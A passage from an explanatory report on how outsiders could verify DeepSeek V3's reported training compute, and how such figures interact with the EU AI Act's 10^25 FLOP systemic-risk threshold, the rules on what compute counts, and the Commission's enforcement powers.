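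Power readings are harder to edit if they come from the electricity supplier. At 700 watts per chip, V3's 2,048 GPUs would have used at most about 1.9 gigawatt-hours in 54 days, or twice that in 108 days. But power use is a poor measure of how much arithmetic chips do. The H100s that trained OPEN-1B drew about half of their maximum power on average while doing only about 5% of the arithmetic they could do. Readings could therefore show that a cluster was busy for 108 days instead of 54, but not that it was training V3.

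Contracts and accounts help most in combination with the logs. Contracts give the number of chips, which sets the total time available, and the logs have to account for all of it:

chips × hours = final run + experiments + other models + serving customers + idle time

DeepSeek's declared cluster could have supplied 11.5 million GPU hours between the V2 paper and V3's announcement. V3's table accounts for 2.8 million of those hours, so outsiders would need logs to account for the other 8.7 million. They would also need a complete list of chips, including High-Flyer's purchases and any smuggled or rented chips. Suppliers such as Nvidia could confirm what they sold to DeepSeek, but not what it bought from a middleman.

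### V3 and the European Union's threshold

Errors that barely affected the public argument could still decide how the law treats a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can contest this presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

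V3's reported compute is about a third of the threshold, and outsiders could not have ruled out a run three times as long as reported.

| V3's pre-training tokens | Simple rule (FLOP) | With attention counted (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 14.8 trillion (reported) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 to 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 29.6 trillion (double) | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 to 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 44.4 trillion (triple) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.11 to 1.15 × 10²⁵ |

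If V3 had been trained on three times the reported tokens, its compute would be just under the threshold by the simple rule and over it with attention counted. The example is partly hypothetical because the original V3 came out before the EU's rules for such models took effect in August 2025, but any developer near the threshold faces the same problem.

The total also depends on which computing counts. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include all computing that directly contributes to updating the weights, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Reinforcement learning seems to count, since it also updates the weights. Including it makes little difference for R1, because R1-Zero's 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP is less than 0.1% of the threshold. Experiments on other models seem not to count, so the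 EU's total is closer to the compute of a final run than to research compute.

Synthetic data is hard to account for. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects that the computing used to generate it has no direct connection to the final training data, because developers rarely use everything they generate. DeepSeek, for example, kept only the good answers its models wrote.

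Technology's Legal Edge reports that the total for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the original model. The totals for the six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs would therefore include R1's compute. It is less clear whether this applies to a model trained on a competitor's answers. If it does, the developer would need to know the competitor's training compute, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-4o.

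The threshold may change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised and that the Commission could change it without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

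A model's reported compute can also affect other companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company modifying someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of V3's reported compute is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but if DeepSeek had understated the total threefold, the true limit would be three times as high.

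The European Commission (2025) exempts developers of free, open-source models from keeping technical documentation on training for regulators, unless the model poses a systemic risk. R1 would probably qualify for this exemption because it has an MIT licence and downloadable weights. A developer that understated its compute could therefore avoid having to produce the documents that might reveal the understatement.

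The Commission can still ask for information directly, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can obtain checkpoints or logs only if the developer saved them during training.
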